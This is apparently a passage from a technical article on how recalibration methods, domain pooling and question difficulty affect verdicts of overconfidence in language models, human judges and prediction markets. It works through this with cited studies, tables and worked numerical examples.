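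Berta and colleagues don't compare the methods' verdicts on overconfidence, but they published the predictions and outcomes from every experiment, so anyone could calculate the mean gaps, temperatures and slopes. None of the experiments included language models.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* compares four maps on five language models and three sets of questions. The confidence came from the wording of the answer, the probabilities of its tokens (the pieces of text that the model generates), or the agreement among repeated answers. This table shows the average calibration error for each source of confidence:

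| Map | Wording | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| Platt | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Isotonic | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Temperature | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.080 |

Every recalibration map removed more than half of the error, and the differences between maps were small compared with the variation across models and question sets. Mean confidence was 5 to 36 points higher than accuracy for every combination of question set and confidence source, so Platt, isotonic and binning maps fitted to those data must lower confidence on average. These gaps are averages over five models, so an individual model could still be underconfident. Without the fitted temperatures, nobody can check whether they also indicate overconfidence.

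Temperature scaling may have done worst because some of the confidences were nearly useless. On one reading-comprehension set, wording was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The best correction for a useless confidence is to replace it with the overall accuracy. Platt scaling can do that with a slope of zero and a suitable intercept, but raising the temperature only pulls every confidence towards 0.5.

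### The closest test of direction

In the V-ECE paper, Berta and colleagues come closest to testing direction itself. As explained earlier, a map recovers less than the full absolute error only if it moves some probabilities the wrong way. Each such move subtracts exactly as much as a correct one would have added, so a map that recovers a share *R* of the error must have moved the wrong way on a share (1 − *R*)/2. Applying this formula to their results gives:

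| Map | Error recovered | Error on which the map moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 84% | 8% |
| Isotonic | 74% | 13% |
| Temperature | 71% | 14.5% |
| Bins of equal width | 59% | 20.5% |
| Bins with equal numbers of answers | 48% | 26% |

The recovered shares are medians from the tests with simulated outcomes, and the right-hand column is approximate because the estimates are noisy. If the medians described one typical classifier, beta and temperature scaling would disagree about the direction of between 6% and 23% of its error. This disagreement could reverse the overall verdict only if the overconfident and underconfident parts of the error were already fairly close in size.

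Berta and colleagues also compared six recalibration maps, not including temperature scaling, on 149 classifiers with real outcomes. They ranked the maps from 1 to 6 by how much error each recovered, so each map would average about 3.5 if none did better than the others. The average ranks ranged from 3.15 to 4.06 for absolute error and from 2.82 to 4.40 for squared error, which also depends on the size of each correction. The closer ranks for absolute error fit the idea that the maps usually agree on the direction of the correction and differ more on its size. This is weak evidence, however, because the ranks would also be close if each map were wrong about different classifiers.

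Berta and colleagues split the error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which could settle whether a verdict of overconfidence depends on the recalibration method. They demonstrated the split on three simulated calibration curves, but they didn't use it to compare families of recalibration methods on real models.

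## Does one scaling factor hide differences between domains?

Most recalibration maps adjust two answers with the same confidence by the same amount, whatever their subjects. Switching from temperature scaling to a more flexible map therefore doesn't help when the model's errors differ between subjects.

### How opposite errors cancel

The pooled calibration curve is a weighted average of the curves for the separate groups:

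$$c(p)=\sum_g s_g(p)\,c_g(p)$$

Here $c_g(p)$ is the fraction of group *g*'s answers at confidence *p* that are right, and $s_g(p)$ is the group's share of all answers at that confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, all with 0.80 confidence, and gets 90 of the history questions and 70 of the chemistry questions right. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so the ECE is 0 and the best temperature is 1. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and unsmoothed binning also leave the confidence at 0.80. But the model is underconfident by 10 points in history and overconfident by 10 points in chemistry.

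The balance depends on the mix of questions. With 400 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, the model would be right 86% of the time. Every method would then raise 0.80 to 0.86, which would make the model look underconfident, and the error in chemistry would grow from 10 points to 16. With the numbers reversed, accuracy would be 74%, and the same model would look overconfident under every method.

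Mean gaps cancel in the same way, as they did across the four groups of questions tested by Khan and Misri.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this hidden error, which is called grouping loss. They split a model's expected loss into three parts. Calibration loss measures how far the stated probabilities are from the calibration curve, and grouping loss measures how far the curve is from each item's true probability. The third part, irreducible loss, remains because an outcome can be uncertain even when its true probability is known.

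For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among items with the same stated probability. In the example with equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, each accuracy is 0.10 from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.01. The model's Brier score is 0.16, and it would fall to 0.15 if the model stated 0.90 for history and 0.70 for chemistry. A recalibration map based only on the stated probability can remove the calibration loss but not the grouping loss, and it can increase the grouping loss if it merges different probabilities, as binning does.

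A perfectly calibrated model can still make very large errors of this kind. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated cancer model that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, compared with only 20% of another. Comparing known subgroups gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, since each subgroup may contain further differences. Using this approach, they found grouping loss in trained image and text networks.

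### Why pooling can flatten the curve

Opposite errors don't always cancel completely. Suppose a forecaster gives the same range of forecasts to two equally large groups of events. The true log-odds are one unit above the stated log-odds in group A and one unit below in group B:

| Stated probability | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency in group A | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
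| True frequency in group B | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Pooled frequency | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The forecasts are too low throughout group A and too high throughout group B, but the slope is exactly 1 in both. In the pooled data, events with a stated probability of 88% happen about 84% of the time, and those at 12% happen 16% of the time. The best temperature for the pooled data is about 1.2, so the forecaster looks overconfident. This happens because a probability near 1 has less room to rise than to fall. At a forecast of 88%, the true frequency is only 7 points higher in group A but 15 points lower in group B.

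If the groups have slopes of 1 and the same mix at every forecast, the slope of the pooled curve on the log-odds scale is

$$1-\frac{\text{variance of the groups' true frequencies at } p}{c(p)\,(1-c(p))}$$

The numerator is the grouping loss under the Brier score. The pooled slope is 0.79 at a forecast of 0.50 and 0.91 at a forecast of 0.88. Because a variance can't be negative, this kind of pooling can only push the slope below 1, which favours a verdict of overconfidence.

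Epidemiologists call this effect the noncollapsibility of the odds ratio. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that it biases an association towards zero but never past it, so pooling groups in this way can weaken the relationship between forecasts and outcomes but can't reverse it.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the flattening in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, using simulated patients from 100 medical centres. Each centre had its own shift in log-odds, drawn from a normal distribution. They fitted a model to patients from 20 centres, then predicted risks at the other centres as if every shift were zero. The calibration slope was 0.95 when the centres differed little and 0.79 when they differed most. Averaging the predictions over the range of likely shifts instead raised the 0.79 slope to 0.98.

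They also give an approximation from earlier work, which implies a slope of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.35\,\sigma^2}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the shifts. In their most varied simulation σ² was about 1.4, for which the formula gives 0.82. For the two groups in the table σ² is 1, and the formula gives 0.86. A pooled slope between 0.8 and 0.9 is thus weak evidence that a model's probabilities are too extreme within any one domain. Someone who doesn't know which group an event belongs to should still soften the forecast, because 84% is the best available estimate after a forecast of 88%.

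The choice of method still matters after splitting the data, because fitting a separate temperature to each group may not reveal their opposite biases. If the forecasts are 0.88 and 0.12 in equal numbers, the best temperature is about 1.2 in each group and in the pooled data. Separate Platt fits do reveal the biases, with a slope of 1 in both groups and intercepts of +1 and −1.

For confidence in a chosen answer, which is normally above 0.5, separate temperatures for each domain work better. If answers given with 0.88 confidence are right 95% of the time in one domain and 73% in another, the best temperatures are 0.67 for the first and 2.0 for the second.

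Pooling can also make the slope too steep if the mix of groups changes with the forecast. Suppose all forecasts of 0.88 were for events in group A and all forecasts of 0.12 were for events in group B. The events in group A would happen 95% of the time and those in group B 5% of the time, so the pooled slope would be 1.5 and the forecaster would look underconfident.

### One temperature for four domains

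Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, show how a single temperature affects language models across domains. Their models read a Chinese text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. They trained each model on 13 million questions, including 10 million general ones, 3 million medical ones and only 24,000 each in law and finance. They then fitted one temperature per model on about 2,000 separate questions.

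For their smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, the fitted temperature was 1.108. This table shows ECE in percentage points on about 305,000 test questions, before and after dividing the same logits by that temperature:

| Domain | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 96,922 | 3.03 | 1.69 |
| Medical | 200,000 | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| Legal | 4,300 | 5.70 | 4.03 |
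| Finance | 3,600 | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| All questions pooled | 304,822 | 1.07 | 0.28 |

Before the correction, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and had no average error on medical ones. Afterwards, it was still overconfident by 1.4 points on general questions but had become underconfident by 1.1 points on medical questions and 2.0 points on financial ones. The pooled ECE is only 0.28 because these errors partly cancel within the shared bins.

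Averaging the four domains' ECEs, weighted by their numbers of questions, removes the cancellation between domains. On that measure the temperature made the smallest model slightly worse. The same calculation for all six models in the family gives a much less favourable picture than pooled ECE. The "unified" models were also trained to find names and other items in a text:

| Model | Temperature | Pooled ECE, before and after | Average domain ECE, before and after |
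|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 1.108 | 1.07, 0.28 | 1.17, 1.37 |
| 2 billion | 1.075 | 1.49, 0.64 | 1.51, 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 1.025 | 1.26, 0.98 | 1.30, 1.10 |
| Unified, 0.8 billion | 1.133 | 1.12, 0.43 | 1.19, 1.05 |
| Unified, 2 billion | 1.062 | 0.92, 0.26 | 1.02, 0.91 |
| Unified, 4 billion | 1.099 | 0.97, 0.14 | 1.06, 1.13 |

Pooled ECE fell for all six models, but ECE averaged across domains rose for two of them. ECE rose in at least one domain for every model except the 2-billion-parameter model without the extra task.

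These errors are small in practice, since a temperature of 1.108 only lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.88. The 95% intervals for accuracy are about ±1.1 points for general questions, ±0.2 for medical questions and between ±1.3 and ±2.0 for law and finance. If the mean gaps are about as uncertain, the underconfidence on medical questions is clear, but the underconfidence in finance is only just distinguishable from chance. The effect of the temperature is more certain, because Yan and Guo compared the same answers before and after the correction.

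A domain's overall ECE can also hide large errors on individual sources. After its fitted temperature was applied, the released 4-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 2.9 points on general questions, but 22.6 points on those from one source, a product catalogue. That source had little effect on the domain's ECE because it had only 3,151 questions, about 3% of the domain.

### Errors that don't follow subject labels

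Comparing domains works only if someone has labelled the groups that matter. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a language model's answers with the same confidence differed in accuracy depending on how popular the people or things in the question were. It also used a decision tree to search for groups automatically, because the important differences may involve several features of a question at once.

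Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a way to find such groups without labels. They define a miscalibration field, which gives the average error for each possible input *x*:

$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y-f(X)\mid X=x\right]$$

Here *f* is the model's probability and *Y* is 1 or 0, depending on the outcome. A negative value means that the probability was too high, so the sign is the reverse of the mean gap. A single outcome says very little about δ(*x*), so they average the errors on similar inputs:

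$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(y_i-f_i)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

The weight *K* is largest for inputs close to *x*. A small neural network determines which inputs are close by converting the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt into 128 numbers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train this network to make the squared local averages as large as possible. If overconfident and underconfident cases are neighbours, their errors cancel in the average, so the training pushes them apart. A penalty prevents the network from isolating every input, because each local average would then be a single random outcome.

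In their simulation with three clusters of inputs, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, although the method had no cluster labels. They then studied 12 language models from four families on four datasets, for 48 model-dataset pairs. Three datasets contained multiple-choice questions, and *f* was the confidence in the chosen answer. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contained pairs of chatbot responses, and *f* was the probability that people preferred the first response. All the models were base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot.

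For each pair, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar marked two regions, one where the estimated error was more than 5 points in one direction and one where it was more than 5 points in the other. They compared calibration error in the worse region with calibration error on the whole test set, using a version of ECE that replaces bins with smooth averages. In 18 of the 48 pairs, the error was at least 6 points higher in the worse region. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a set of exam questions, it was about 12 points higher, and the region contained 41% of the test questions.

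They report that the worst region contained 41% of the test examples on average across the 18 pairs. However, the sizes they list for the individual pairs average only about 26% and range from 0.7% to 48%. The smallest region comes from a test set of roughly 1,200 questions, so it contains fewer than ten.

Seven of the 18 pairs also involve HH-RLHF. As with any event forecast, a negative field there means overconfidence only if the stated probability is above 0.5.

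Searching for the worst region will find some apparent errors by chance. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes used for training and repeated the procedure 20 times for six selected pairs. The real gaps were larger every time, but the shuffled data still produced a gap of 6.3 points for the pair with the largest real gap, 13.5 points. In the other five pairs, the shuffled gaps averaged between 0 and 4 points. Repeating the procedure with different random starting points gave similar fields, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98.

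In 16 of the 48 pairs, the regional gap was below 1.5 points, so there was little difference to hide. Some models were also overconfident almost everywhere on a dataset. In such cases, a single correction can remove much of the error because it moves confidence in the right direction for nearly all the answers.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling reduced the overall calibration error, but had inconsistent effects inside the discovered regions and often made well-calibrated cases worse. A local correction based on the estimated field reduced the error in both kinds of region without harming the well-calibrated cases. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was greatest where the field varied most. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, so its failures there support the argument that the stated probability alone doesn't contain enough information.

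For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, the overconfident and underconfident regions each contained a mix of subjects. Fitting a separate temperature for each subject would therefore still apply the same temperature to some overconfident and underconfident answers.

### Prediction markets have different slopes too

The problem also occurs in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents is commonly read as a 70% probability. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. He fitted Platt slopes and intercepts to prices between 5 and 95 cents. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 cents, which he calls underconfidence.

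These are some of the slopes on Kalshi, according to how long before the contract closed the trade took place:

| Domain | Under 1 hour | 24 to 48 hours | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
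| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

With a slope of 1.83 and no intercept, a political contract at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out. With the slope of 0.69 for weather in the last hour, a contract at the same price would have about a 64% chance. Sports accounted for two-thirds of the trades on Kalshi and politics for less than 8%, so a slope fitted to all trades together would mostly describe sports.

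The political result doesn't depend on the Platt curve. When Le fitted isotonic regression to each domain, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a frequency of 88.6% in politics, 69.1% in weather, and between 73.8% and 77.6% in the other four domains. Politics also had an ECE of 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 points or less elsewhere. Its average Platt intercept was close to zero, which makes its slopes easier to interpret than those for cryptocurrency, where intercepts were often large.

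Within politics, pooling again gave a misleading slope. One to three hours before closing, the pooled slope was 0.93, which suggests slight overconfidence. But contracts about the Trump administration, which made up 63% of these trades, had a slope of 1.08, and those about the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81. A small group about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that events with higher prices happened slightly less often.

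The slopes also depend on how trades are weighted. Those in the table count a trade of 1,000 contracts 1,000 times. If each trade counts once, the political slopes fall by 0.33 on average, from about 1.50 to 1.17. By this measure, prices in political markets were still too close to 50 cents, but by much less.

Many trades depend on the outcome of the same event, so millions of trades contain far fewer independent results. Accounting for this made Le's standard errors about 50 times larger than treating every trade as independent. He also fitted a statistical model that separates real differences in the slopes from estimation noise across 216 combinations of domain, time and trade size. Roughly half of the variation in the slopes was noise. Domain, time and trade size together explained about 46% (95% interval 31% to 62%).

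After this adjustment, slopes in politics were still clearly above the average for all domains, and slopes in weather and entertainment were below it. Slopes in sports, cryptocurrency and finance were indistinguishable from the average. Political underconfidence also appeared on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency.

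## Are models overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones?

Difficulty is another way to group a model's answers. Psychologists have long found that people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) credits a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff with drawing attention to it. In that study, people answering two-option general-knowledge questions were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more right.

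*Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) describes a later test in which Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of US states. When people judged which state had more people, their average confidence was 75% and their accuracy was 68%. On questions about voting rates and education levels, accuracy was only about 50%, and overconfidence was greater because confidence fell less than accuracy.

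### Evidence from language models

Michael and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their study of 11 language models. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. They kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, about 6,300 in six sets. These are averages over the 11 models, in percent:

| Question set | Confidence | Accuracy | Mean gap (points) |
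|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school admission test) | 84 | 59 | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers, about half of them false) | 69 | 52 | +17 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92 | 82 | +10 |
| LifeEval (guessing ages at death) | 61 | 53 | +7 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 91 | 96 | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82 | 94 | −12 |

Weighting each set by its number of questions gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the overall averages Michael and colleagues report (88% and 79%), but the gap between confidence and accuracy is still 9 points.

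The models were overconfident on the four sets with the lowest accuracy and underconfident on the two with the highest. However, HaluEval is a poor test of difficulty because the models assessed supplied answers instead of producing their own. A positive gap there means that their confidence in those answers was too high on average.

The LSAT-AR average combines two groups of models. Four models got at least 95% of the 86 puzzles right and were underconfident by about 2 points on average. The other seven got between 29% and 45% of the same puzzles right and were overconfident by about 41 points. A question's difficulty therefore depends partly on which model is answering.

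The six sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25. It must guess his likely age at death and give the probability that this guess is within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age or the permitted error (1, 5, 10 or 20 years). US life tables give the true probability that any guess falls within the permitted error. Difficulty is 1 minus that probability for the best possible guess.

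When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, average confidence was 34.2%, but the chance of being that close was only 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the chance of success did.

For each model, Michael and colleagues also fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The slope was 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. The average was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models, so the strength of the effect varies across language models.

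Some models may have memorized the life tables. A language model acting as judge found strong evidence of this in 22% of all responses, and in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses with no such evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of memorization but still had a slope of only 0.18, so memorization can't be the only reason for the low slopes.

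The LifeEval result also depends on which outcome the probability refers to. A 34% chance of being within one year is a 66% chance of missing, and the models missed about 90% of the time. They were overconfident about succeeding but underconfident about missing, which was the more likely outcome. With the 20-year limit, success was more likely, and they were underconfident about that too.

More recent models don't all follow the pattern. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 50 four-option questions in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of a specific word from a book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

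On these unknowable questions, the best-calibrated models were modestly underconfident. They often stated 25%, the chance of a random guess, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the models were right much more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Its ECE was 0.069, so its average underconfidence was at most about 7 percentage points. These results suggest that hard questions don't always cause overconfidence, since the unknowable ones should have caused the most.

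With only fifty questions, though, the accuracy of a model guessing at random would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce the part of this error that comes from the choice of questions. The wrong options may also have been easier to rule out than intended, which would make a stated confidence of 25% too low.

### Sorting questions by their results

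If analysts define difficulty by how often a model is right, they can find a hard-easy effect even when the model is perfectly calibrated across all questions combined. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question and gets 50% of the harder half and 90% of the easier half right. It looks overconfident by 20 points on the harder half and underconfident by 20 points on the easier half. These errors cancel when the halves are combined, as errors in different domains can.

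Questions labeled hard and easy may really differ in difficulty, but sorting them by the model's results can make it look overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones even when they don't. Suppose a model has exactly a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 70% confidence. An analyst runs 1,000 questions three times each and calls a question hard if the model missed it at least twice. On average, 216 questions will be "hard", with an accuracy of 29% in those runs, and 784 will be "easy", with an accuracy of 81%. The model looks overconfident by 41 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 11 on the easy ones, although its stated confidence was correct for every question.

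If the analyst keeps these labels but measures accuracy on new attempts, both groups will be right about 70% of the time and the effect will disappear. The problem is worse with one attempt per question, because the "hard" questions are then all the ones the model got wrong and the "easy" questions all the ones it got right.

### How noise can point both ways

Random error in the probabilities causes a related problem, even when the analyst knows the true chances exactly. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* and found that the same data could show either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how they grouped the judgements. They explained this with a model in which random error makes people's reports differ from their true judgements.

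Here is an invented example with 300 events. A third of them have a true probability of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8. The forecaster usually states the right value but sometimes states one of the others:

| True probability | States 0.2 | States 0.5 | States 0.8 | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.65 |
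| Share that happen | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | |

The last column groups the events by true probability. Events with an 80% chance received an average forecast of 65%, and those with a 20% chance received 35%. The forecasts were too close to 50%, so the forecaster looks underconfident.

The bottom row groups the same events by stated probability. Of the 90 events forecast at 0.8, 60 had a true chance of 0.8, 20 had a chance of 0.5 and 10 had a chance of 0.2. On average, 48 + 10 + 2 = 60 of the 90 happen, or 67%. Events forecast at 0.2 happen 33% of the time. The forecasts are too extreme by this grouping, so the forecaster looks overconfident.

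A temperature of 2 makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated when they are grouped by stated probability, changing 80% to 67% and 20% to 33%. But it lowers the average forecast for events with an 80% chance from 65% to 58%, so grouping by true probability shows even more underconfidence. As with pooled domains, someone who has only the forecast should still use the corrected value.

The same noise produces a hard-easy effect in a quiz. If the three levels are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 instead, the model's average confidence is 67.5% on the hardest questions, which is 7.5 points too high, and 82.5% on the easiest, which is 7.5 points too low. Overall, there is no gap between average confidence and accuracy.

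Brenner and colleagues replied that the mean gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't depend on how the data are grouped. If the gap is positive, the judge is overconfident on average, and they argued that it is wrong to use an index whose sign depends on the grouping. In the event example, the forecaster's average confidence in the more likely outcome is 68% and the forecaster is right 60% of the time, so the mean gap is +8 points. This counts a forecast of 0.5 as 50% confidence. Noise may explain this overconfidence, but a user who relied on the forecasts would still be misled.

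### How much of the effect is an artefact?

Juslin and colleagues argued that psychologists had accepted the hard-easy effect too readily. One of their reasons was that the confidence scale is limited. On a question with two options, confidence in the chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%, so a person with 50% accuracy can't be underconfident and a person with 100% accuracy can't be overconfident. Near either end of the scale, random errors in reported confidence can go in only one direction.

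A second problem is that overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy appears on both axes. Suppose someone has a true accuracy of 75% and always states 75% confidence. If by luck they score 70% on one test and 80% on another, they look overconfident by 5 points on the first and underconfident by 5 points on the second.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned this into a general condition. Across a series of tests,

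$$\mathrm{cov}(\text{accuracy},\text{mean gap})=\mathrm{cov}(\text{accuracy},\text{confidence})-\mathrm{var}(\text{accuracy})$$

A hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each point of accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect when accuracy differs between tests only by chance, because good luck raises accuracy without raising confidence.

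One of Merkle's examples shows how large this effect can be. A judge knows the exact chance of being right on every question. That chance is 50% for three-tenths of the questions, 100% for another three-tenths, and 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for a tenth each. If the tests are random samples of these questions, overconfidence falls by about 0.77 points for each extra point of accuracy. On tests of 50 questions, accuracy would typically vary by about 6 points, so a test 6 points below average would show nearly 5 points of overconfidence.

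Juslin and colleagues then reviewed 130 samples from studies of two-option questions. In 35 of them, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities. The other 95 had no documented random selection and may have included more trick questions. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% with random selection and 64% in the others. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by an average of 1 point in the first group and 9 points in the second.

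Both groups of samples still showed a hard-easy effect, with overconfidence falling by 0.53 points per point of accuracy in the random samples and by 0.72 in the others. Juslin and colleagues had the original data for 17 of the random samples, so they could try to remove the artefacts. They used half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence, and adjusted for errors near the ends of the scale. The slope went from −0.63 to −0.20, with a 95% interval of ±0.27, so the corrected data are compatible with no effect or a substantial one.

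Random selection didn't remove all overconfidence either. Brenner and colleagues had already pointed to random samples in which people were overconfident whenever accuracy was 65% or lower, by 7 points on average. Juslin and colleagues reviewed samples with accuracy below 70%, matched for difficulty, and found that overconfidence averaged 5 points with random selection and 10 without it. They attributed the remaining overconfidence largely to artefacts, which they expect to produce overconfidence whenever accuracy is below about 75%.

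For that reason, they consider overconfidence more convincing when accuracy is above 75%, where the artefacts should push towards underconfidence. Among studies that gave people randomly selected questions, they found none with statistically significant overconfidence at that level of accuracy. Some language models come closer to meeting this standard. On BoolQ, which also has two options, nine of the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested had accuracy above 75% and were overconfident by 8 to 15 points. With about 2,500 questions, the sampling error in accuracy is less than 1 point. However, mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the gap. Most of the same models were also underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN.

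### Measuring difficulty separately

Analysts need to measure difficulty without using the answers they are judging, because otherwise sorting questions by difficulty can itself create the effect. They can set difficulty in advance, as in LifeEval, or estimate it from other people's or models' results. They can also estimate it from separate attempts by the same model, as Juslin and colleagues did with separate halves of the questions.

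*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets difficulty by hiding information. In one task, an auditor must judge whether an AI worker leaked a secret letter by putting it at a certain place in a file name, where a letter could also match by coincidence. If the auditor knows the secret letter and it matches, the chance of a leak is 26/27, or 96%. If the auditor knows only that the secret is one of four letters, and any of them matches, the chance is 87%. With eight possible letters, it is 76%.

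A perfect forecaster's confidence would fall exactly as these chances do, so it would have no gap at any level. The benchmark is therefore well suited to testing the hard-easy effect, but the main comparison of 16 models used only the middle level and measured the distance from the true probabilities, not the direction of the error.

Other models' results don't always show how hard a question is for the model being tested. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes difficulty for a reference population from one model's confidence, and points out that a model can be very confident on a problem that most of the population finds hard. For example, seven of the 11 models did badly on the LSAT-AR puzzles, so judging difficulty by their results would class the puzzles as hard even for the four models that solved nearly all of them.

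*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested whether a model's own record adds any information beyond this shared difficulty. It measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one among questions with identical difficulty scores. An estimate based on the model's past results beat its stated confidence by 5 percentage points, compared with 8 when difficulty varied. Some of what makes a question hard therefore seems to be specific to the model.

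Asking the model to rate difficulty avoids using its answers, but the ratings may not be informative. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked how often they succeeded.

A hard-easy effect can appear even when questions are grouped by their exact chance of success, as in the noisy quiz. The model really is overconfident on average in the hard groups and underconfident in the easy ones, but the cause might be random error in its confidences rather than a tendency to be too sure on hard questions.

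### What one temperature does

When confidence in a chosen answer is above 0.5, a single temperature moves hard and easy questions in the same direction. Suppose a model states 0.80 on hard questions and 0.90 on an equal number of easy ones:

| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Share right | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| After the best temperature, *T* = 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
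| After Platt scaling, slope 3.4, intercept −4.3 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence on the hard questions from 20 points to 16, but increases underconfidence on the easy ones from 6 points to 10. Platt scaling corrects both groups exactly, with a slope far above 1. As with the storm forecasts, a reader would therefore infer from the temperature that the model was overconfident, but from the slope that it was underconfident.

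The Platt slope depends on how well the model's confidence separates hard questions from easy ones. Suppose its confidence is instead 0.90 on a third of the hard questions and 0.80 on a third of the easy ones, with accuracy unchanged within each group. The hard-easy effect becomes slightly larger, with gaps of +23 points on hard questions and −9 on easy ones. But answers at 0.80 are now right 72% of the time and those at 0.90 are right 84% of the time, so the Platt slope falls to about 0.88. The best temperature is still above 1, at about 1.4. A hard-easy effect can therefore occur with a Platt slope above or below 1.

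If a model gives hard and easy questions the same confidence, no recalibration map based on confidence alone can correct both. The same problem arises with questions from different domains. Fitting separate temperatures for hard and easy questions would help, but only if the analyst can tell them apart before knowing whether the answers are right.

LifeEval is an exception because its probabilities lie on both sides of 0.5, so one temperature can reduce both overconfidence and underconfidence. If every answer had the average confidence for its limit, a temperature of about 0.44 would fit the one-year and 20-year results best. It would lower confidence at the one-year limit from 34% to 18%, closer to the true 9.6%, and raise confidence at the 20-year limit from 80.5% to 96%, closer to the true 92%. A temperature below 1 implies that the models' probabilities were not extreme enough.

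## What happens on questions where mistakes are costly?

Besides difficulty, another reason to judge some questions separately is that wrong answers differ in how much harm they do, which accuracy and ECE don't measure. In content moderation, a miss leaves harmful material online, while a false alarm blocks something harmless. In medicine, false reassurance can delay treatment, while a needless warning may lead only to an extra test. People may also act on the words a model uses to describe the chance of a flood or a drug reaction.

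In these cases, the probability that matters is usually the probability of harm. If a model assigns a post a 10% chance of being harmful, it is 90% confident that the post is harmless, but that may not be enough to justify leaving the post online.

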